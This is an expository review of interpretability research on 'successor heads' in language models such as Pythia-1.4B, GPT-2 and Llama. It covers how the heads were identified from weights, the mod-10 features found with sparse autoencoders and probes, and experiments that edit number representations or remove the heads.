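Language models count in ordinary text as well as in arithmetic, for example when they continue a numbered list or name the month after January. To find the attention heads responsible, Gould and colleagues multiplied together the weights of trained models, without running any prompts. This is possible because a head's OV matrix can be analyzed separately from its attention.

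### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

For each head, Gould and colleagues compute the effective OV circuit,

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E),

which reads from right to left. The embedding matrix W_E supplies the vector for "Monday", and MLP0, the MLP in the model's first layer (numbering starts at zero), turns it into a new vector of the same length. Multiplying by W_OV gives what the head would write if it attended only to "Monday", and the unembedding W_U converts the result into token scores. If the head is a successor head, "Tuesday" should get a higher score than the other six days.

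Doing this for every token produces a table with one column per input token and one row per output token. The researchers can run MLP0 once per token, since it isn't a matrix, and use ordinary matrix multiplication for the rest.

Elhage and colleagues' original formula applied W_OV directly to the embeddings in W_E, without MLP0. But a head in a later layer never receives the embedding alone, because MLP0 has already added its output to the residual stream.

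The formula still simplifies the head's input. The successor head that Gould and colleagues studied most closely is in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. In a normal run, this head receives the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the twelve earlier layers, while the formula passes on only the output of MLP0. The missing contributions could change what the head writes. However, the formula gives correct successors for hundreds of different tokens, so MLP0's output probably contains the information the head needs.

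### The successor score

To decide which heads qualify, Gould and colleagues assembled eight lists of items with a fixed order.

| Task | Range | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 to 200 | 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty | 20 |
| Ordinal words | first to tenth | 10 |
| Days | Monday to Sunday | 7 |
| Abbreviated days | Mon to Sun | 7 |
| Months | January to December | 12 |
| Abbreviated months | Jan to Dec | 12 |
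| Letters | A to Z | 26 |

Only the days and months wrap around, so "Monday" counts as the successor of "Sunday" and "January" as the successor of "December". The other lists end, so "200" and "Z" have no successor. The dataset has 1,041 tokens, including variants of the same item, such as a word with and without a space before it.

A head is correct on a token if it gives the true successor a higher score than every other token in the same task. The head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it is correct, and a head with a successor score above one half counts as a successor head.

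A head that only copies its input fails this test, because passing requires ranking "Tuesday" above "Monday" when the input is "Monday". A head with random outputs would also do poorly, scoring less than 3% by the author's calculation from the 294 items in the table.

The test is also lenient because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days and could still rank below thousands of unrelated tokens. Short lists have little effect on the total, so a head could fail on every weekday and still qualify.

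The mix of tasks also differs between models. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so its vocabulary contains only the numbers 1 to 9 from the longest list. Its successor score therefore depends almost entirely on words and letters, while GPT-2's also depends heavily on numbers. A successor head in Llama-2 can't turn "14" into "15" in one step, because neither number is a single token.

### Which models have successor heads

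Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. The presence of such heads across this range suggests that training often arrives at the same solution.

GPT-2 Large has no head above the threshold of one half, although GPT-2 Small and the larger GPT-2 XL both have one. As in Pythia-1.4B, the highest scores in GPT-2 Large belong to only a few heads. The threshold is arbitrary, and several heads in GPT-2 Large may each do part of the task while scoring below it.

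In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 (head 0 in layer 12) scores about eight times as high as the next-highest-scoring head. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the second head scores at most about 12.5%.

The researchers also chart the scores by task for the best heads in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, but don't list the values. This breakdown matters more than the total for the claim that one head handles many kinds of sequence, because the total gives so much weight to long lists.

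Gould and colleagues also tested successor heads on Roman numerals, which were not among the eight tasks used to identify them. They tested all the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters. The results were mixed, but many heads scored highly, including those in every Pythia model tested. The best head in the original Llama-7B did not generalize well to Roman numerals. Some difficulty is understandable, because "I", "V" and "X" are also letters, and "I" is a common English word.

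### Emergence during training

Gould and colleagues calculated the best successor score at successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and of a version of GPT-2 Medium trained at Stanford. Successor heads emerged during training, but without the consistent abrupt transition that researchers have seen with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it.

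The curves show the best score at each checkpoint, so they may switch from one head to another as training proceeds. Gould and colleagues present the emergence of successor heads as further evidence that these heads help a model predict its training text. The timing alone is weak evidence, because many components change during training and a rising score does not measure how much a head contributes to predictions.

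### Predicting successors without the head

The formula for the effective OV circuit has several factors, so the successor might already be available before the vector reaches the head. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) explains that a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices could in principle count without any attention or MLP layers, if the input vector for each number matched the output vector for the next.

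GPT-2 models generally can't do this because they use the same matrix for input and output. A token's vector usually matches itself best, so without further processing the model would mostly repeat its input. Pythia models have separate matrices, so the possibility is more serious for L12H0.

Gould and colleagues tested whether the output of MLP0 already predicts the successor in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They used the Tuned Lens, a trained map that estimates the best next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. Their short prompts ended in an item such as "January", and the full models tend to complete them with the successor. Applied to the output of MLP0, the lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It mostly predicted common continuations of the last word, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

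This makes it unlikely that MLP0 already supplies the successor as a finished prediction. The comparison with the heads' scores is not quite fair, though. "Time" and "morning" belong to none of the eight tasks, so the successor was apparently compared with the whole vocabulary, while the test for heads compared it only with items from its own list. Applying the same rule to both would show how much the head adds.

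The control also can't show that the successor head is essential, although Gould and colleagues conclude from it that the head is. Some component after MLP0 has to produce the successor, but it could be another head or a later MLP.

### The greater-than bias

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also generally gives higher scores to wrong answers that come after the true successor than to those that come before it. For the input "fifth", the head gives the highest score to "sixth", and "eighth" tends to score higher than "second". Gould and colleagues called this the greater-than bias and examined it in all the tasks.

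The bias alone could not make a head pass the successor test. A head that favoured every later item equally and chose among them at random would do well near the end of a list, where few later items remain, but the author calculated that it would score only about 9% overall.

The bias does, however, show that the head must receive information about the tens digit or the number's overall size, in addition to the units digit. A units circle represents 26 and 46 by the same point, so a head that received only the units digit of 35 could not favour 46 over 26. The mod-10 features that Gould and colleagues found in the same vectors do not reproduce the bias, and the researchers acknowledge that the head must use other numeric information.

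The head uses more than a position modulo 10. The additional information could be an encoding of the number's value, but separate digits would also be enough if the head could use the order of the tens digits.

The bias may arise because text often skips ahead in a sequence. A race report may mention the runner who came first and then the one who came third, and a date range may start in March and end in June. Here, promoting all later items would help the model even when the immediate successor is wrong. Gould and colleagues observed L12H0 helping with predictions of this kind in ordinary text, but they did not test whether such cases cause the bias.

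### Earlier signs of the same mechanism

A few months earlier, L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had identified a similar head in GPT-2 Small in a hackathon report, *One is 1*. They compared how the model continues sequences of digits, number words, months, days and letters. They changed prompts such as "1 2 3 4" to "1 2 3 3", so that the model no longer predicted the right answer, and then restored the output of one head at a time from the original run.

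In four of the five tasks, restoring head 9.1, in layer 9, recovered more of the original preference for the correct answer than restoring any other head. It recovered 21% for digits, 30% for number words, 24% for months and 29% for days. For letters it recovered 72%, slightly less than head 10.7, but this test used only seven prompts because GPT-2 Small often fails to continue the alphabet.

L and colleagues also examined the OV matrix of head 9.1. Given a number, the matrix often promoted the next number or a higher one, but sometimes promoted lower ones. They suggested that 9.1 might be a "next" head as well as a copying head. The tendency towards higher numbers resembles the greater-than bias, but they did not measure it separately.

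Teplica's August 2023 report is about counting in DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2. The first ten principal components of the embeddings for the numbers 0 to 361 all combined a slow variation with a pattern that repeated every ten numbers. In about a third of the most important MLP neurons, a period of 10 explained most of the activity, while another third varied mainly at low frequencies. This again suggests a mixture of information about digits and rough size.

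Teplica found no single head that could account for counting in this small model. A reduced version with all the MLPs but only six attention heads predicted the next number 86% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the full model. Removing pairs of these heads usually lowered accuracy by about as much as expected from removing each one separately, so the heads did not seem to back each other up.

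Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, independently found head 9.1 while tracing how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. The head had a successor score of about 87% on numerals from 1 to 97. In Llama-2-7B they found a similar head, 20.17, which scored 33.3%, compared with an average of 0.46% across the model's 1,024 heads. That score would fall below the threshold used by Gould and colleagues, but the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because they used different tests.

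### Attention and later layers

The effective OV circuit describes what the head outputs when it attends to the right token, but in real text the head must first attend to "Monday" among many other words.

Lan and colleagues traced how this works in GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." An earlier head, 4.4, links neighbouring members of a sequence, but only if they are in order. In a prompt with months in order and numerals in random order, it connected the months but not the numerals. Another head, 7.11, appears to carry this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 attends strongly to the most recent member. Lan and colleagues therefore argue that a successor head alone isn't enough to continue a sequence.

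Attention patterns alone are just as incomplete. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters by selecting heads with concentrated attention at the last item of a sequence. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate put 91% of its attention on the preceding item and only 7% on the last one. In OLMoE, the leading candidate put 95% on the last item, as expected of a successor head, yet removing it and the next four candidates lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Xu did not calculate effective OV circuits, so these heads may not be successor heads in Gould and colleagues' sense.

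A study of other operations suggests that weights predict, within limits, what heads write in context. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads in six models on 20 relations, such as a country and its capital. The correct token had to rank in the top 10 of the whole vocabulary, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which is a stricter test than comparing tokens within one list. They then ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted.

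In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures was 0.85 for capitals, whether the head attended only to the country or freely to the whole prompt. For a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head attended only to the word but 0.36 when it attended freely, so the context can evidently change what a head does. One of the relations is a case of succession, linking a year to the following year. Removing the highest-scoring heads for this relation reduced accuracy from 92% to zero in one of the models.

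Context also matters because a head can have several functions. For example, L12H0 helps Pythia-1.4B complete acronyms, which a test based on eight ordinal sequences cannot detect.

The formula also multiplies the head's output directly by the unembedding, which leaves out the MLP in layer 12 and the eleven further layers of Pythia-1.4B. These contribute to the prediction too, and may strengthen the signal from L12H0, cancel it or make it unnecessary.

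When Lan and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vectors between GPT-2 Small's layers, the correct successor usually did not become the top prediction until after the MLP in layer 9. This MLP comes right after head 9.1, and they suspect that it is mainly responsible for producing the successor, while the head adds support or acts as a backup. Their finding is compatible with the head's high successor score, because the head can promote "5" over "4" in its own output even if the model as a whole still ranks "4" higher until the MLP's output is added.

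## Mod-10 features shared by numbers, months, days and letters

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B uses the same OV matrix to turn "14" into "15" and "Monday" into "Tuesday". The matrix might contain hundreds of unrelated pairs, or the vectors for numbers, months and days might have something in common that lets one operation work on all of them. Gould and colleagues looked for such a common element in the output of MLP0, which is the head's input in the effective OV circuit.

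### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅₁₂v₅₁₂.

The directions v are the autoencoder's features, and they are the same for every token. The activations a depend on the token and are never negative. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty for active features, so most activations for any one token end up at zero. Ideally, the few nonzero activations correspond to recognisable properties, such as ending in 3. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels, such as which digits a number contains.

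Gould and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 512 features on the vectors for number tokens from 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and for days, months and other lists. They held out 10% of the tokens. Numbers made up most of the data because a more balanced set would have been too small for the autoencoder to work on held-out tokens. The researchers therefore interpreted only the features it learned for numbers, and tested separately whether these applied to other sequences.

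The autoencoder had 512 features for 501 numbers, so it could have given each number its own feature. If numbers share features, it is not because the autoencoder had too few.

### The most important feature of a number

To find the feature that matters most for "13", the researchers multiplied the autoencoder's reconstruction of the vector for "13" by the OV matrix and the unembedding, which gave a probability for "14". They then repeated the calculation with one feature removed at a time. The most important feature is the one whose removal lowers that probability most.

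They did this for the numbers from 0 to 99 and grouped them by last digit, so 3, 13, 23, ..., 93 form one class. On average, 58.5% of the tokens in a class had the same most important feature. If every number had depended on its own feature, the figure would have been 10%.

A number's most important feature was usually strongly active only on numbers with the same last digit. These activations connect the feature to the last digit. The percentage alone does not, because a single feature common to all hundred numbers would have scored 100%. Still, about four numbers in ten depended most on some other feature, so the pattern holds for most numbers but not all.

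Gould and colleagues trained the autoencoder 100 times and averaged the most common feature for each class over the runs. These ten directions, f₀ to f₉, are the mod-10 features. When they multiplied f₃ by the OV matrix and the unembedding, numbers ending in 4 got high scores, and the other features worked the same way. They found similar patterns in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium with the same autoencoder settings.

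A sparse autoencoder could find ten separate features even if the model represents digits on a circle, which needs only two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* explains that if the autoencoder used only two directions, both would have to be active for almost every point on the circle, which the training penalty discourages. It incurs a smaller penalty by learning many directions around the circle and activating just one or a few for each point.

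The mod-10 features could therefore be ten points on a digit circle. By the author's calculation, neighbouring features would then have a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The similarity would be near 0 if each digit had its own independent direction. Gould and colleagues do not report this comparison, so finding the features doesn't show whether the digits lie on a circle.

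### Checks with a probe and with single neurons

An autoencoder can produce patterns that reflect its own training more than they reflect the model, so Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder modulo 10 from the same vectors. The probe has one direction for each remainder, and these had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the corresponding mod-10 features. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

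However, the average covers only matching pairs. If the digits lie on a circle, the probe's direction for 3 would also resemble the features for 2 and 4. The similarities within non-matching pairs would show how specific the agreement is to each digit.

The researchers had trained the probe only on numerals. They then tested it on 102 other tokens, and it gave the right remainder for 94 of them. Guessing would have got about ten right. The eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV".

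The main text says the test tokens were the other seven lists used to identify successor heads, which would include letters. The appendix instead lists number words, ordinal words, Roman numerals, months and days. Three of the failures are Roman numerals, so the appendix is probably right, and the result doesn't show that the probe works on letters.

The test is also better evidence for a shared position than for a shared remainder. Most of the words stand for small positions, so the probe could classify "July" correctly just because its vector resembles the one for "7". Only items above ten can show whether the same direction also applies to 17 and 27. The probe classified every number word from "eleven" to "nineteen" correctly, but those words also have close counterparts among the numerals.

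As a second check, the researchers ablated the neurons in MLP0 one at a time and measured how much the probability of the successor fell, averaged over the numbers from 0 to 99. Among the 16 neurons with the largest effect, the most common pattern was a spike in activity every ten numbers. At least two of these neurons contribute to f₆, so single neurons don't correspond exactly to single features. But the neurons are part of the model itself, so the period of 10 can't be an artifact of the autoencoder or the probe.

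### Separating position from type of sequence

If "February" and "second" share a position, it should be possible to separate that position from whatever marks one as a month and the other as an ordinal word. Gould and colleagues proposed that each vector is a sum of two parts:

vector("February") = position 2 + month.

Two linear maps are trained to split a token's vector into its position in a sequence and the type of sequence, with the two parts constrained to add up to the original vector. Adding the position part of "February" to the sequence-type part of "first" should then produce the vector for "second".

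They identified the resulting vector with a separate decoder that recovers a token from its MLP0 output. This decoder was right for 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens from the general vocabulary. The table shows how often the recombined vectors decoded to the right token, and how often the successor head then turned them into the right successor.

| Test | Recombined token | Successor after applying the head |
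|---|---|---|
| 500 held-out pairs | 100% | 90% |
| Roman numerals | right except for I, V and X | 12.5% |

The held-out pairs were new combinations, but their tokens could have appeared in other pairs during training. Roman numerals are a harder test because the maps had never been trained on them. Gould and colleagues took the position from each numeral from I to XII and the sequence type from the first item of another list. This failed only for I, V and X, because they are also the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet. Combined with "1", they gave 9, 22 and 24 instead of 1, 5 and 10.

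Most of the lists have no 22nd item to match V, the 22nd letter. Combined with the other sequence types, V gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February", as expected if only the last digit of 22 counted. X, the 24th letter, was less consistent, giving "fourth" among the ordinal words but "December" rather than "April" among the months.

The split worked much less well once the successor head was involved, even though training had also rewarded correct successors. Combining the position of III with the type of "1" should produce "4", but the head's top prediction was "Fourth". For VI, the top prediction was "VII" instead of "7". Both predictions had the right position but the wrong sequence type. With months, the top prediction was often a meaningless fragment such as "cs".

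Gould and colleagues conclude that the position map also captures some information about the type of sequence. The decoder doesn't use this information, but the successor head passes it on to the output. So even if the decoder separates position from type cleanly, the head may not process them independently.

### Probes for other remainders

If the features reflect base ten, probes for remainders in other moduli should be less accurate. Gould and colleagues trained a probe for every modulus from 2 to 25 on the numerals from 0 to 500. On held-out numerals, the probes for 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20 tied for the highest accuracy. The probes for the primes 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 had the six lowest scores.

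The training and test sets were not perfectly separate, because "123" could be in the training set and the same number with a space before it in the test set. But this would help every modulus, so it can't explain the advantage of 10 over 7.

Remainders modulo 4 and 20, unlike those modulo 2, 5 and 10, also depend on whether the tens digit is odd or even. The vectors must therefore contain information about the tens digit that the mod-10 features lack.

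On words, the modulo-10 probe had the highest accuracy, even though smaller moduli are easier to guess (a random answer modulo 2 is right half the time). The results for weekdays and months can be compared with the natural lengths of those cycles, 7 and 12.

| Probe | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo 7 | 0 of 7 | not given |
| Modulo 10 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| Modulo 12 | not given | 8 of 12 |

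Modulo 10 works better than modulo 12 even for months, although the year has twelve of them. The modulo-7 probe's score of zero on weekdays doesn't show that weekdays lack a seven-day pattern of their own. A random guess modulo 7 is right one time in seven, so random answers would miss all seven days about a third of the time. More importantly, the probe had to learn remainders modulo 7 from numerals and did badly there, so it had little to transfer to weekdays.

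### Where the shared features fail

The modulo 10 probe recognised only four of the seven weekdays, Monday to Thursday. This is still well above chance, since guessing would get that many right only about 0.3% of the time. The mod-10 features do worse than the probe on weekdays. When Gould and colleagues multiplied these features by the OV matrix and the unembedding, the scores for weekdays and letters showed no clear pattern of successors. The head must therefore use other information when it turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "A" into "B".

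Months fit better, but ten features cannot distinguish twelve months. January and November, the 1st and 11th months, have to share f₁, while February and December have to share f₂. f₁ behaves like November and f₂ like February, so no feature corresponds to January or December. The probe also misclassified these two months.

The same limit applies to numbers. 5, 35 and 95 all share f₅, so it can't identify 36 as the successor of 35. The features represent only the units digit and don't capture the greater-than bias.

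### Weekdays and months on their own circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used a different method to study weekdays and months. The researchers took GPT-2 and Mistral 7B sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text and grouped features with similar directions. They then reconstructed the model's vectors from each group alone and plotted the results. In both models, one group placed the weekdays in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

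The probes for weekdays and months use the same circular map as the digit probes, but with 7 or 12 positions instead of 10. Neighbouring weekdays are therefore about 51 degrees apart, and neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. The twelve-point circle places December next to January and, unlike the mod-10 features, keeps all the months separate.

| Month | Position | Mod-10 feature | Angle on the month circle |
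|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | f₁ | 30° |
| February | 2 | f₂ | 60° |
| October | 10 | f₀ | 300° |
| November | 11 | f₁ | 330° |
| December | 12 | f₂ | 0° |

To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then changed the model's vector at the word "Monday", moving it to another day's point on the circle and replacing the rest of the vector with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, so the angle on the circle carries most of the information about the day that the model needs for this task.

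GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can arrange days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

Mistral's vectors for "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found little support. Clock times shifted a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while a move of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

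Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. Part of the stepwise change comes from the scores for the weekday words, but some remained when the researchers excluded those words.

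This makes the weekday circle more similar to the mod-10 features than it first appears, because a sparse autoencoder could describe seven separate states with seven features. The two findings differ mainly in that the circle describes how the weekdays are arranged relative to one another, while the mod-10 features describe what a weekday or month has in common with numerals. The vectors have enough dimensions to represent both the arrangement and the shared features.

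### From circles to sums in base ten

What researchers find also depends on which layer they study. Gould and colleagues studied the first layer's MLP output for a single token, with no date question to answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* followed the whole calculation in Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The month circle was present across the layers at the word "August". At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, a circle for the resulting month appeared reliably only from about layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs by layer 18.

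At that layer, the model evidently adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to find the month six months after August. The researchers copied the part of the vector that holds the result from a months question into an addition prompt. The model then gave the expected sum, such as 14 for this example, in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. When they instead copied the result from "6+8=" into a months question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Later layers therefore convert 14 to February.

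The model's errors fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was higher and the answer wrapped around to a new year. If the model were turning by a fixed angle on a circle of months, questions that wrap around would be no harder than the others. For many of the month questions it got wrong, the copied vector still produced the right sum, so the model made the mistake when converting the sum back to a month.

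The intervention on the weekday circle is compatible with this two-step process. It changed the vector at the word "Monday", before the model had moved information about the day to the end of the prompt. Moving "Monday" to another point on the circle would change the answer whether the later layers rotate the circle or convert the day to a number and add.

This explanation combines results from different models, and nobody has yet shown that Pythia-1.4B has both kinds of structure at the successor head's input. If the output of MLP0 contains a seven-point circle, the head could use it to find the next weekday, which would explain why it does not need the mod-10 features for weekdays. A circular probe on MLP0's output vectors would test this.

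*Arithmetic in the Wild* also found that months correspond to numbers much more clearly than weekdays do. When the researchers copied weekday sums into addition prompts, the answers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 rather than day 1. Another intervention worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday day 2. The researchers suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering for the model to learn. Calendars differ on whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday, whereas dates often give the month as a number.

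## Editing number representations and removing successor heads

Probes and sparse autoencoders find a number's digits in a model's vectors, but the model may not use those digits. To test this, researchers have changed a digit inside a vector and checked the model's answer. They have also removed attention heads to see which predictions get worse.

### Flipping one digit

On the prompt "375 + 0 =", Llama 3 8B normally answers 375. Levy and Geva ran such prompts for every number from 0 to 999, edited the layer 3 vector at the number's position, and let the model continue. They chose layer 3 because the probes already read the digits accurately there, and because they expected that the model had not yet passed the number on to the end of the prompt.

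Reversing the vector along the two directions of a digit's probe makes half a turn around the digit circle, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325, flipping the hundreds digit 875 and flipping the units digit 370. If p is the part of the vector h that lies along the two directions, the edited vector is

h − p − a · p.

The first subtraction removes the old digit, and the second adds the new digit, which lies on the opposite side of the circle. With a = 1, the edit is just a half turn, but Levy and Geva used a = 19.

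| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

The paper defines a close answer as one that is less than one step of the edited digit from the target. For the units digit, only the target itself meets this definition. But the close rate for that digit is more than three times the exact rate, so the count must include answers that are exactly one step away.

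Levy and Geva compare these results with two baselines. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended number 0.1% of the time, and an edit along a linear direction for value did so less than 1% of the time. Both baselines have to produce one specific number out of a thousand, whereas the digit flip changes only one of the three digits.

A stricter baseline is an edit that only erases the units digit, so the model writes a random one. This would give exactly the right number 10% of the time, not far below the reported 15%, and come within one step of the target about 28% of the time, by the author's calculation, compared with the reported 50%. The close answers are therefore better evidence for the circle than the exact ones. They suggest that the edit moves the digit to the far side of the circle but does not place it precisely. The 35% of units answers that missed by one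 are split between two neighbouring numbers, so the target was no more common than its neighbours were on average.

The close rate is less informative for the hundreds digit because any answer within 100 of the target counts as close, and about a fifth of the numbers below 1,000 meet that condition.

Leftover information about parity could explain some of the near misses. Changing 375 to 370 turns an odd number into an even one, but the edit affects only the two probe directions. *The Representational Geometry of Number* reports a separate parity direction. If that direction still marks the number as odd, 369 and 371 fit the edited vector about as well as 370 does. Reversing the parity direction when editing the circle would test this.

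### The scaling factor and redundant codes

Levy and Geva scaled up the edit because they suspected that the model represents numbers in more than one way and that a larger component would have more influence. They searched for the largest scaling factor at which the model still output a number, since very large factors made it produce other tokens.

Making the edited component 19 times as long as the original weakens the result, because it takes the vector far outside anything the model normally computes. The model also rescales each vector before passing it to the next attention heads and MLP, so one very long component shrinks all the others, including those for the two digits that should stay the same. These effects may cause some of the failures. The paper gives no success rate for a half turn without this scaling, so it does not show that the model responds to a digit circle of ordinary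 size.

Researchers have had to amplify edits in other settings too. In Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), getting the model to produce a synonym instead of an antonym took about four times the normal activation of the relevant feature, still a much smaller factor than 19.

The need for a large factor doesn't necessarily mean that other codes exist. A probe's directions are the best ones for reading a digit, which can differ from those along which the model writes it. Least squares avoids directions in which other information interferes, even if the digit varies strongly along them. The probe's plane may then contain only a small part of the digit's representation, so a plain half turn in that plane would barely change the digit. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding the difference between the average vectors for numbers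 with tens digits of 2 and 7.

Levy and Geva offer two explanations for the limited success. The model may have secondary representations of the number, or some of the information may leave the number's position before layer 3. Baeumel and colleagues' results make the second explanation less likely. They found that when Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers, information about the operands reaches the last token of the prompt only at about layer 15 or 16. Information about the number could still have moved earlier to an intermediate token, such as the plus sign.

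A separate code for size is one candidate for a secondary representation. After a hundreds flip, such a code would still indicate about 375 while the digit circle indicates 875. After a units flip, the two would differ by only 5. If the model relied heavily on the size code in this task, hundreds flips should fail much more often than units flips, but the exact success rate was 15% for both. The size code therefore seems to matter little when the model repeats a number, although a factor of 19 might overpower it.

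The comparison with the linear edit would be fairer if it included how often each method came close to the target. Without that measure, an edit that aimed for 325 and produced 331 would count as a failure, even though it changed the value by almost the right amount.

### Changing "fifth" into "seventh"

Gould and colleagues edited the input to the successor head in Pythia-1.4B using the mod-10 features from their sparse autoencoders. To move "fifth" two places along, they computed

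MLP0("fifth") − k · f₅ + k · f₇

and multiplied the result by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. If the edited vector behaves like the one for "seventh", "eighth" should get the highest score of all the ordinal words, and it did.

For most sequences, the researchers set k equal to the amount of f₅ in the original vector, so the edit removes the old feature and adds the new one at the same strength. Months needed twice that amount. They had tried multiples from 0 to 3, looking for one that changed an item's position without changing its type of sequence. These edits are therefore much closer to normal sizes than the digit flip is.

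When the target digit was larger than the original, the edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. These figures appear to include cases where the two digits are the same, which test nothing because the edit adds back exactly what it subtracts. Without them, the rates are about 85% for the numbers and 40% for the months, by the author's count from the paper's results table.

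The table also shows that the edits could turn January into February or March, but not into April or any later month. Edits to number words worked much better. Those that increased the last digit of the words from "ten" to "nineteen" succeeded about nine times in ten, again by the author's count, even though the researchers had selected the features using numerals. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a probe's success on number words, because the edits changed the output of a component of the model. The features could not steer weekdays or letters.

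Edits to a smaller digit often failed by giving a number that was 10 too high. For example, the paper reports that replacing f₅ with f₃ to change 35 to 33 gave high scores for 43 instead. These are probably the numbers before the head adds one, since a successor head should output 34 for 33 and 44 for 43. In the table for 20 to 29, about two thirds of the edits to a smaller digit had this error.

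Gould and colleagues attribute this error to the greater-than bias, the head's tendency to promote later items. Adding f₃ raises the scores of all numbers ending in 4, and the bias then favours 44 over 34. The rest of the vector for 35 can't easily explain the error. A stored tens digit of 3 would favour 33 over 43, and so would a rough encoding of size, since 33 is closer to 35.

The vector arithmetic and the digit flip test different things, so their success rates aren't comparable. Levy and Geva ran the rest of the model after each edit and counted a success only if the model answered with the intended number. Gould and colleagues used only the head's weights and the unembedding, and compared scores within one list. Their edits show how the head responds to mod-10 features, but not that the edited item would change Pythia-1.4B's output.

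### Removing the successor head in ordinary text

To find out what the head does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. At each position, they replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much this increased the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

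They sorted the cases in which the head reduced the loss by what it seemed to be doing:

- In succession, the correct token is the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attends most. An example is "14- and", followed by "15".
- In acronyms, the last letter of the correct token is the first letter of the token to which the head attends most. An example is "Microsoft Test Manager (", followed by "MT".
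- In copying, the correct token is one of the five most attended tokens.
- In greater-than cases, the correct token comes later in a sequence than one of those five, but is not an immediate successor.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than cases together made up about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fit none of these categories. Completing an acronym, such as by supplying the "T" of "Test", has little to do with counting, so the head evidently has at least two quite different functions.

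These shares describe how the head's benefits are divided, not how much the head improves the model's predictions overall. They also leave out the positions where its output makes the prediction worse. The definition of succession is broad too. Any of five tokens can supply the match, so some matches in a passage full of dates or numbers will be coincidences.

Gould and colleagues then reversed the test by starting with text that requires counting. They collected 64 prompts in which the next token continues a numbered list, a series of footnotes or a similar sequence. One prompt contains an item beginning with "(A)" and ends just before the "B" of the next item. In all 64, removing the successor head lowered the score of the correct token more than removing any other head did.

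The test doesn't establish their conclusion that the head is necessary for numbered lists. The head can have the largest effect even if the model would still predict "B" without it. Measuring how often the model gets the next item wrong after removing the head would show whether it is necessary.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A head's direct effect on a prediction comes from its own output, which stays in the residual stream until the unembedding turns it into scores. Its indirect effect comes from later attention heads and MLPs, which receive that output and can change their own outputs in response. The total effect is the result of changing the head's output along both paths.

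To measure the direct effect, researchers run the model normally and replace the head's output only at the end. To measure the indirect effect, they pass the replacement to later layers and restore the original output at the end. To measure the total effect, they leave the replacement in place throughout.

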